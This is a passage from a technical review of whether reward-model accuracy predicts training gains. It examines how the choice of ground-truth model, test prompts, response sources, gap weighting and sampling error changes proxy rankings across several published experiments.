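Each proxy picks the same responses whichever ground-truth model scores them, so the difference comes from the ground-truth models. Wen and colleagues attribute the fall to flaws in the proxies beyond independent noise. But it may partly be an error in the noisier ground-truth model, which was trained on worse labels, because a damaged reward model is least reliable on extreme selections. A developer using the clean model would conclude that heavy selection is safe, while one using the noisier model would stop earlier.

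### Thirteen proxies under ArmoRM and Skywork

Shang and colleagues repeated part of their main experiment with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B instead of ArmoRM as the ground truth, both for labelling the test pairs and for measuring the gains. This test is more realistic because both ground truths are finished public models. They trained the policy Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct against 13 proxies. The new ground truth had been one of the original proxies, so ArmoRM took its place, leaving twelve proxies common to both versions.

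The order of those twelve changed almost completely. The Spearman correlation between their accuracies under the two ground truths, calculated from the published tables, is 0.18, and the correlation between their gains is 0.10.

Five of the twelve proxies come from the same Skywork series as the new ground truth, and most of the change in ranking follows the split between those five and the other seven. The table below also covers harm-aware accuracy, which Shang and colleagues tested alongside plain accuracy. It does not penalize a wrong ranking when every dispreferred response scores below the policy's average proxy reward, because policy-gradient training makes responses with below-average scores less probable anyway. The correlations and selection regrets cover all 13 proxies in each version.

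| | ArmoRM as ground truth | Skywork as ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy of the five Skywork proxies | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Mean accuracy of the seven other shared proxies | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Spearman, plain accuracy with gain | -0.12 | 0.76 |
| Spearman, harm-aware accuracy with gain | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Selection regret, plain accuracy | 18% | 5% |
| Selection regret, harm-aware accuracy | 0% | 0% |

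When ArmoRM is the ground truth, the two groups are equally accurate. When the Skywork model is the ground truth, its relatives are seven points more accurate and take the top five places for gain. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the models share errors. The Skywork series scores well on RewardBench 2, so its models may agree with one another partly because they are right.

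Four of the five relatives are built on Qwen3 models, while the ground truth is built on Llama 3.1, so a shared base model cannot explain their lead. A shared training recipe is the more likely cause. Weak evidence suggests that the base model matters too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which is outside the series but has the same base model as the new ground truth, rises from eighth to fourth place among the twelve. One proxy is not enough to separate the effect of the base model from that of other things it may share with the ground truth.

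The family effect also inflates the correlation between accuracy and gain. If a ground truth gives an advantage to proxies from its own family when it labels the test pairs, and to the policies trained with them when it scores those policies, then accuracy will predict gain even if no user would notice an improvement. Among the eight proxies outside the Skywork series, the correlation for plain accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.51. That is still well above the correlation under ArmoRM, so the family effect probably explains only part of the difference. The gains also varied more between runs under the Skywork ground truth, with standard deviations of about 0.1 for most proxies, compared with 0.015 or less under ArmoRM.

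Harm-aware accuracy kept its advantage over plain accuracy when the ground truth changed, at least for this policy, but the finding that plain accuracy hardly predicts gain did not hold. Harm-aware accuracy has no selection regret under either ground truth, but the proxy it selects changes from GRM-Llama3.2-3B under ArmoRM to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B under the Skywork model. When measured by the other ground truth, these proxies fall 13% and 15% short of the best available gain, respectively. Zero selection regret therefore means only that the metric selected the proxy with the highest gain under that particular ground truth.

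The policy trained with InternLM2-1.8B-Reward got worse under every judge. It lost 1.9 points of reward according to ArmoRM and 1.8 according to the Skywork model, while all the other proxies produced gains of about half a point or less. When a GPT model compared its responses with those of the untrained policy, the trained policy won 0.9% of the time. Yet the proxy's accuracy was unremarkable, at 83% under ArmoRM and 77% under Skywork. Changing the ground-truth model is a good way to confirm a failure this severe, but it does not help ranking accuracy predict one.

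### A GPT model as the final judge

For all four of their policies, Shang and colleagues also replaced the measure of success with a GPT judge's win rate against the untrained policy. ArmoRM still supplied the labels for accuracy. This removes one cause of inflated correlations, because the model that grades the policies no longer grades the proxies. The correlations below are again calculated from the published tables:

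| Policy | ArmoRM gain with win rate | Plain accuracy with win rate | Harm-aware accuracy with win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.54 | -0.08 | -0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.83 | -0.24 | -0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that the trends they found with ArmoRM as the judge persist, including the advantage of harm-aware accuracy over plain accuracy. The table only partly supports this. Harm-aware accuracy clearly beats plain accuracy for one policy and is about level with it for the other three. For the Qwen policy, the two metrics rank the proxies identically, so their results could not have differed.

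The ArmoRM gains and the win rates agree moderately to strongly, except on Qwen, but they can differ widely for a single proxy. On Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B has the highest plain accuracy and a middling ArmoRM gain, yet its policy has the lowest win rate of the 13, at 64.6%. RM-Gemma-2B has the lowest accuracy, but its policy has the highest win rate, at 76.9%.

These orders are noisy because each win rate comes from one training run and 500 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about two points, and many neighboring proxies are closer than that. With 13 proxies, a Spearman coefficient must also reach about 0.56 to differ reliably from zero. The GPT judge is a model with its own preferences, so its order cannot settle which of the other two is right.

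### Human votes and checkable answers

Developers can check how far to trust a ground-truth model by comparing its preferences with people's. *DualEval* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) did this for two reward models before using them to rank 18 language models. One is a proprietary 32-billion-parameter model from LM Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the proxies in the experiment above. The table gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which each model picked the response the human voter preferred.

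| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Despite its high RewardBench 2 score, the public model is only slightly more accurate than chance on coding, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 64%. If the votes were the truth and errors were independent, this model would be a very poor ground truth for coding, because a ten-point difference between two proxies would shrink to 1.5 points. In mathematics, the same difference would shrink to about four points.

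The votes also contain errors, and the same formula can correct for them. Suppose that a single vote matches the majority's preference 80% of the time, independently of the model's errors. A measured 57.3% then corresponds to 62% agreement with the majority, and 73.9% corresponds to 90%. But this assumption cannot hold in mathematics, where the proprietary model scores 87.5%, because it limits the measured score to 80%. Either people judge mathematical answers more consistently than assumed, or the model has learned mistakes that voters often make. The second explanation is possible because the model comes from the organization that collects the votes, although the test votes were not in its training data.

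If the Skywork ground truth used above agrees with people about as rarely as its 8-billion-parameter relative does, then reward models that score 85 to 90% against it must share some of its errors. This comparison is loose, because the two experiments use different pairs, and answers from frontier models may be harder to tell apart than those in older training data.

Li and colleagues found that the choice of reward model changed the ranking much less when they added correctness labels, which don't depend on taste. They compared rankings of 18 language models under a proprietary and a public reward model. With reward scores alone, the two rankings differed a great deal, with Spearman correlations of 0.42 for coding, 0.62 for mathematics and 0.35 for other expert knowledge. In these three domains, they also combined the scores with results from benchmarks where a program or a reference answer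 decides correctness, which raised the correlations to 0.96, 0.99 and 0.84. The fourth domain, everyday requests, has no such labels, and its correlation was 0.25.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that correctness labels stabilize the ranking, which they do, but largely by outweighing the reward model. With the public model, the combined ranking matched the public Arena leaderboards about as well as the correctness labels did alone: 0.79 against 0.76 for coding, 0.69 against 0.68 for mathematics, and 0.66 against 0.70 for other expert knowledge. The unreliable reward model therefore did little to harm or improve the combined ranking.

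Correctness has limits as a ground truth for reward models. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematical checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are never complete. Li and colleagues used a language model to settle ambiguous answers, so some of their labels still depend on a model's judgment. Correctness also cannot rank two right answers or two stories. Preference Proxy Evaluations uses human votes, which cover those cases but also reflect the voters' preference for longer responses. A proxy that ranks well on both kinds of label is a safer choice than one that ranks well against a single ground-truth model, because votes and program checks are unlikely to fail on the same pairs.

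### Why gap weights add to the exposure

A new ground truth can change plain accuracy only by reversing labels. If two ground truths disagree on 5% of pairs, a proxy's plain accuracies under them can differ by at most five points. Gap-weighted accuracy has no such limit, because the new ground truth also changes the weight of every pair. In the tenth-power example, rescaling the rewards reversed the order of two proxies without changing any labels.

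Changes in labels and weights can also compound each other. Suppose a proxy ranks 85 of 100 pairs correctly, and every pair has a reward gap of 0.2. Its plain and gap-weighted accuracies are both 85%. A second ground truth reverses five of the pairs that the proxy had right and gives each a gap of 3, perhaps because each contains an odd response that the second ground truth scores extremely low. Plain accuracy drops to 80%, but gap-weighted accuracy drops to 16/34, or 47%, because those five pairs now carry 44% of the weight. The lower score exposes an important flaw in the proxy if the second ground truth is right about the odd responses, but makes a good proxy look bad if it is wrong.

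Gap weighting, however, makes the comparison between proxies somewhat less sensitive to random noise in the ground truth. In the earlier model with normally distributed rewards and independent noise, suppose the ground truth orders 80% of pairs correctly and two proxies order 90% and 80% correctly. The proxies' plain accuracies against this ground truth are 0.78 and 0.73, so about half of the ten-point difference between them remains. Their gap-weighted accuracies are 0.88 and 0.83, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 under a perfect ground truth, so about four fifths of the difference remains (calculated before rounding). Gap weighting preserves more of the difference because noise mostly reverses pairs whose ground-truth rewards are close, and those pairs have little weight.

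Gap weighting is therefore riskier when the ground truth has the wrong scale or makes large, systematic mistakes, and safer when its errors are small and random. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Shang and colleagues tested it across ground truths, but a developer can do so easily by scoring the same pairs with a second model from another family. If the plain accuracies stay the same while the weighted ones change, the two ground truths differ on the size of the gaps. A few human judgments on the pairs with the largest weights would then show which one is more accurate.

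## How the choice of held-out data changes the ranking

Even with the ground truth fixed, which proxy ranks first can depend on the test data. Shang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their 13 proxies on three datasets, using ArmoRM as the ground truth each time, and a different proxy was the most accurate on each dataset. The table shows six of the 13 proxies.

| Proxy | UltraFeedback (%) | WildChat-IF (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
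|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 86.4 | 84.6 | 70.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 84.4 | 87.6 | 71.2 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 82.8 | 74.0 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 85.6 | 72.0 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8 | 73.8 | 38.7 |

UltraFeedback is a large public collection of preference pairs. WildChat-IF contains instruction-following prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Random guessing scores 50% on both and 25% on RewardBench 2, where the proxy must pick the best of four responses, so only the rankings can be compared across columns.

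Across all 13 proxies, the UltraFeedback order has a Spearman correlation of only 0.35 with the WildChat-IF order and 0.39 with the RewardBench 2 order. The last two agree much better, at 0.87, perhaps because most RewardBench 2 prompts also come from WildChat users. (These correlations, and the others given below for this experiment, are calculated from the published tables.)

The datasets differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the quality gap between paired responses. Any of these could change the ranking, and experiments that vary one at a time show how much each matters.

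### The mix of prompts

A proxy's accuracy on a mixed test set is an average over kinds of prompt, so when proxies have different strengths, the mix can determine which one ranks higher. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for RewardBench 2. The best model trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT on the Tulu preference data scored 74.3% on factuality and 71.3% on focus. The best one trained from the same base model on the Skywork data scored 62.9% on factuality and 93.7% on focus. On a test set with only these two kinds of prompt, the Tulu-trained model would rank higher if more than about two thirds were factuality prompts, and the Skywork-trained model would rank higher otherwise.

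Base models also have different strengths. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 71.6%, while one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 69.9%, even though its overall score was higher.

This suggests testing proxies on the kind of prompt that the policy will receive. Wen and colleagues checked whether doing so improves predictions. They divided RewardBench into five categories, measured accuracy and the share of gain kept in each, and correlated each category's accuracy with every category's share. For each category's share, the table compares its correlation with accuracy in the same category to its average correlation with accuracy in the other four.

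| Category of the gain | Best-of-1280, same category | Best-of-1280, other categories | PPO, same category | PPO, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

For best-of-n, matching the category raises the correlation by 0.13 on average, with the largest increase in mathematics. For PPO, the average improvement is only 0.03, and matching makes the prediction worse in two of the five categories. Accuracy on safety prompts predicts the PPO gain on chat prompts better (0.61) than accuracy on chat prompts does.

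The difference makes sense because best-of-n handles each prompt separately, so its result on a mathematics problem depends only on how the proxy scores answers to that problem. PPO changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt, so a proxy's mistakes on one kind of prompt can affect the policy's answers to another. Wen and colleagues suggest the same explanation. If the training prompts cover several tasks, a developer who uses PPO therefore can't judge a proxy for one task by its accuracy on that task alone.

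Smaller changes to the prompts matter too. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o to rephrase a growing share of the test prompts or replace them with new prompts of the same category, but still judged the policies on the original prompts. Accuracy on the rewritten prompts predicted best-of-n results almost as well as before, but its Spearman correlation with PPO results kept falling as the share of rewritten prompts grew.

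The surprising effect of rephrasing questions may be partly due to the instructions given to GPT-4o. Both versions told it to turn any safety-related prompt into a new, safe one, which removed unsafe requests from the test. Accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor of PPO gains in four of the five categories and the second best in code, so a rewriting that kept the unsafe requests might have had a smaller effect.

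### Which models wrote the responses

During policy training, the proxy reward model scores only the policy's responses. Benchmarks usually use responses from other models, and sometimes the bad ones are produced artificially. RewardBench 2, for example, uses responses from 20 models. Some of its factually wrong answers come from a model instructed to make subtle errors, and the wrong answers in its Focus domain answer a slightly altered version of the question. A proxy might reliably detect such errors but miss those a particular policy makes.

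Wen and colleagues tested whether responses from the policy make a better test. They kept the RewardBench prompts but sampled all the responses from a single model, and repeated this for four models, one of which was the policy:

| Source of the test responses | Spearman with best-of-1280 gain | Spearman with PPO gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs, from various models | 0.753 | 0.610 |
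| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |

The policy's own responses gave the worst predictions for best-of-n and the best for PPO. Even for PPO, Qwen2's responses were better for picking the single best proxy, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.60 compared with 0.55 for the policy's. The last four rows are averages over 64 redrawn test sets. A single redraw typically moved a correlation by about 0.04, so most differences between neighbouring rows are small by comparison. Wen and colleagues conclude that a developer may not need responses from the policy.

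That conclusion probably depends on their proxies. All ten reward models learned from the same prompts and responses and differed only in how many labels were flipped, so none had an advantage on any particular model's writing. Razin and colleagues trained proxies on different sets of responses, and changing the source of the test responses nearly reversed their ranking. A proxy trained only on the policy's responses correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs from the policy and 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs, while one trained only on UltraFeedback responses scored 58.7% and 76.2%. Public reward models are also trained on different data, so a developer choosing among them has more reason to test on the policy's own responses.

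### How far apart the paired responses are

A pair with a large reward gap is usually easier to rank than one with a small gap, so proxies score higher on a benchmark with more large-gap pairs. The choice of benchmark could also change which proxy scores best if some proxies do better on large gaps and others on small ones.

Suppose a test set contains wide-gap pairs, with a gap of 1, and narrow-gap pairs, with a gap of 0.2. Proxy A ranks 95% of the wide-gap pairs and 60% of the narrow-gap pairs correctly. Proxy B ranks 85% and 75% correctly. Neither proxy changes, but their scores depend on the mix:

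| Share of wide-gap pairs | A, plain accuracy | B, plain accuracy | A, gap-weighted | B, gap-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.5% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 78.6% |
| 40% | 74.0% | 79.0% | 86.9% | 82.7% |
| 80% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 84.5% |

B has higher plain accuracy in the first two rows, and A does in the last. A's accuracy is 10 points higher than B's on wide-gap pairs and 15 points lower on narrow-gap pairs, so the held-out set must have at least 1.5 wide-gap pairs for every narrow-gap pair (60% wide-gap) for A to match B overall.

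Gap weighting counts each wide-gap pair five times as much, so A needs only 0.3 wide-gap pairs for every narrow-gap one, or 23% of the total. More generally, if $w$ is the share of wide-gap pairs, $g_{\text{wide}}$ and $g_{\text{narrow}}$ are the two gaps, and $\delta_{\text{wide}}$ and $\delta_{\text{narrow}}$ are A's lead on the wide-gap pairs and B's lead on the narrow-gap ones, A has the higher weighted score when

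$$\frac{w}{1-w} > \frac{\delta_{\text{narrow}}}{\delta_{\text{wide}}}\cdot\frac{g_{\text{narrow}}}{g_{\text{wide}}}$$

For plain accuracy, the last factor is 1. The more the gaps differ, the fewer wide-gap pairs A needs to win, and the less the exact mix matters once it has enough. But even with weighting, the ranking depends on the mix. B still wins the first row, and if a benchmark has no wide-gap pairs, no weighting can reveal A's advantage.

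The mix of wide and narrow gaps therefore affects what accuracy measures, but benchmark builders often choose it for other reasons. They may prefer wide gaps because the labels are more reliable, or narrow gaps because the test is harder. Drawing pairs of responses at random from the policy avoids this choice, since gaps of each size then occur as often as they do in the policy's output. With such pairs, gap-weighted accuracy gives the proxy's share of the best-of-2 gain, as shown earlier. Random pairs may be less suitable for heavier optimization, which moves the policy toward responses that are rare at the start.

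Where the two responses fall in the quality range also matters. Wen and colleagues generated many responses to each prompt, sorted them by ground-truth reward and divided them into bins. For each combination of bins, they drew 64 test sets, taking the preferred response from one bin and the dispreferred response from another, and checked how well accuracy predicted the share of gain kept.

For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs combined a preferred response from the middle of the range with a dispreferred one from lower down. For PPO, they combined a response near the top with one from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to the strength of the optimization. PPO optimizes more strongly, so the policy's responses come to rank high under the ground truth, and the proxy has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

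This explanation is more convincing for PPO than for best-of-n. Choosing one response out of 1,280 is also strong selection, so it should also depend on how the proxy orders the best responses. Because the ten proxies differ mainly in noise, the middle and lower pairs may predict well because they measure that noise most precisely. If so, the finding might not hold for public reward models, whose errors are more varied. The PPO result has the clearer practical use. A developer planning a long training run should include pairs in which both responses are good, even though human annotators find those the hardest to label.

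### Benchmark accuracy and training results

Wen and colleagues changed one property of the test data at a time. Shang and colleagues tested whether accuracy on a public benchmark can replace accuracy on the prompts used for training, a question developers face in practice. They trained four policies on UltraFeedback prompts with each of the 13 proxies, then compared the policies' ground-truth gains with the proxies' plain accuracy on 500 of those prompts and with their accuracy on RewardBench 2. They left out RewardBench 2's Ties domain and relabeled the rest with ArmoRM so that both tests used the same ground truth.

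| Policy | Spearman, UltraFeedback accuracy | Spearman, RewardBench 2 accuracy | Selection regret, UltraFeedback | Selection regret, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | -0.24 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | -0.12 | -0.40 | 18% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | -0.21 | -0.89 | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3% | 6% |

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor for every policy, by both measures. For OLMo, the proxies that were most accurate on RewardBench 2 were almost exactly the ones that produced the smallest gains. The top-ranked proxy on the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, produced the smallest gain of all 13 proxies for OLMo and the second smallest for Llama-3.2-1B.

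InternLM2-1.8B-Reward produced the largest gain of the 13 proxies for OLMo and the smallest for each of the other three policies. A benchmark that ranks the proxies in one fixed order therefore cannot be right for all four policies.

Shang and colleagues take the results as a warning against testing reward models on prompts unlike those used for training. The warning is reasonable, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because RewardBench 2 also has different responses and the proxy must pick the best of four instead of the better of two. Accuracy on the training prompts was also a poor predictor, with correlations from -0.21 to 0.34.

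Another experiment by Shang and colleagues, from the same work, makes the explanation less certain. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on WildChat-IF instead of UltraFeedback and measured accuracy on WildChat-IF prompts, so the test data again matched the training data. The correlation between plain accuracy and gain was -0.27, with a selection regret of 16%. Harm-aware accuracy did slightly better, with a correlation of -0.15 and a regret of 12%. That is a small improvement on plain accuracy, but neither measure would have been useful for choosing a proxy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 proxies and produced the largest gain.

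UltraFeedback accuracy had a correlation of 0.07 with the WildChat-IF gains, which is close to zero but higher than the -0.27 for WildChat-IF accuracy. Matching prompts therefore don't explain why UltraFeedback accuracy was the better predictor. For this policy, the choice of training prompts also had little effect on which proxies worked well, since the gains from the two training datasets had a correlation of 0.80. The choice of test data had a larger effect on which proxies appeared to be good, since the accuracies on the two datasets had a correlation of only 0.35.

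These gains are noisy. On WildChat-IF, repeated runs with the same proxy had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06 for most proxies, while the average gains for all proxies except InternLM2-1.8B-Reward were between 0.30 and 0.39. The experiment also covers only one small policy. It shows that matching prompts is not enough, though doing so may still help.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Wen and colleagues found that test responses from the policy itself are not clearly better, whereas Shang and colleagues recommend staying close to the policy's training data. The two findings mostly concern different changes to the test data. Wen and colleagues kept the prompts and changed which model wrote the responses. Shang and colleagues changed the prompts along with everything else, and neither of their two test sets consisted of responses from the policies they trained. When Wen and colleagues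 did change the prompts, predictions for PPO got worse, which agrees with Shang and colleagues' recommendation.

The two experiments also used different kinds of proxy. Ten reward models that share their training examples and differ only in label noise should rank in a similar order on almost any sensible test set, because the noisier ones are worse everywhere. Public reward models have different strengths and weaknesses, so the choice of test data can change their ranking. This would explain why accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with PPO gains in the experiment with the ten models, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 had mostly negative correlations with policy-gradient gains in the experiment with public models.

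The training method also matters, and public benchmarks have predicted results better for best-of-n, even when the benchmark's prompts differ from those used for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between benchmark accuracy and best-of-n performance across 113 reward models. Wen and colleagues had several open reward models each choose among 32 responses to the prompts of MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded by GPT-4o. Reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy generally led to higher MT-Bench scores, although models with similar accuracy still produced noticeably different results.

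Finally, the correlations come from very different amounts of data. Wen and colleagues combined 90 pairings of proxy and ground truth, drawn from only ten reward models. Shang and colleagues calculated each correlation from 13 proxies and one ground truth, and with so few points the difference between 0.13 and -0.24 could easily be chance. RewardBench 2 did worse for all four policies, which is more persuasive, but these are not four independent tests because the policies share the same proxies and accuracies.

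### Sampling error

Part of any change in order is luck in which pairs the test set happens to include. If a proxy ranks a share $p$ of all possible pairs correctly, its measured accuracy on $N$ independent pairs has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 83%, which is typical of the UltraFeedback results, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The 13 accuracies span less than nine points, so many models with adjacent ranks are too close to order reliably. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B leads on UltraFeedback by 1.4 points, or seven pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B ranks first on WildChat-IF, but it beats its 8-billion-parameter relative by only one pair, which is weak evidence that it is more accurate. Larger shifts between the datasets are harder to attribute to chance. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B trails the OffsetBias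 model by 6.8 points on UltraFeedback but leads it by one point on WildChat-IF.

Sampling error can't explain why RewardBench 2 predicts training results poorly. Without the Ties domain, the benchmark has more than 1,700 prompts, so the standard error is about 1.1 points, while the proxies' accuracies range from 39% to 74%. It ranks the proxies more precisely than the UltraFeedback sample does, but its ranking predicts training results less well. Accuracies on single domains are less reliable. The instruction-following domain has 160 prompts, so an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of almost four points.

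Comparing two proxies on the same pairs reduces the error, because some pairs are hard for both. Let $b$ be the share of pairs that only A ranks correctly and $c$ the share that only B ranks correctly. The difference in accuracy is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose proxy A scores 85% and proxy B scores 82% on the same 500 pairs, with only A correct on $b$ = 7% of them and only B correct on $c$ = 4%. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so A's three-point lead is about twice the standard error. If each proxy had its own random set of 500 pairs, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the same lead would be unconvincing. Each proxy would need about 1,260 pairs to match the precision of the shared test. Sharing the pairs wouldn't improve precision if the proxies' errors were unrelated, but reward models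 tend to make errors on the same pairs.

Both formulas assume that the pairs are independent. But five responses to one prompt form ten pairs, and if the proxy scores one response incorrectly, it can get four of those pairs wrong. Treating the ten pairs as independent therefore makes the result look more certain than it is. A simple remedy is to resample whole prompts many times, recalculate the difference in accuracy each time, and see how much it varies.

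Gap weighting adds to the uncertainty by shrinking the effective sample size. If errors are equally likely on all pairs, the standard error of gap-weighted accuracy follows the first formula with $N$ replaced by that effective size. Suppose 490 of 500 pairs have a gap of 0.2 and the other ten have a gap of 5. The gaps add up to 148 and their squares to 269.6, so the effective size is $148^2/269.6$, or about 81. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error rises from 1.8 percentage points to 4.4. One error on a wide-gap pair lowers the weighted score by 3.4 points but plain accuracy by only 0.2. If a proxy makes fewer errors on wide gaps, as most should, the true uncertainty is smaller than this estimate, but ten pairs are too few to show that a particular proxy does.

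More pairs reduce all of these errors, but when Wen and colleagues enlarged their test sets, the correlation between accuracy and the retained share of gain eventually levelled off. Beyond that test size, changing which prompts and responses the test contains improves predictions more than adding more of the same.
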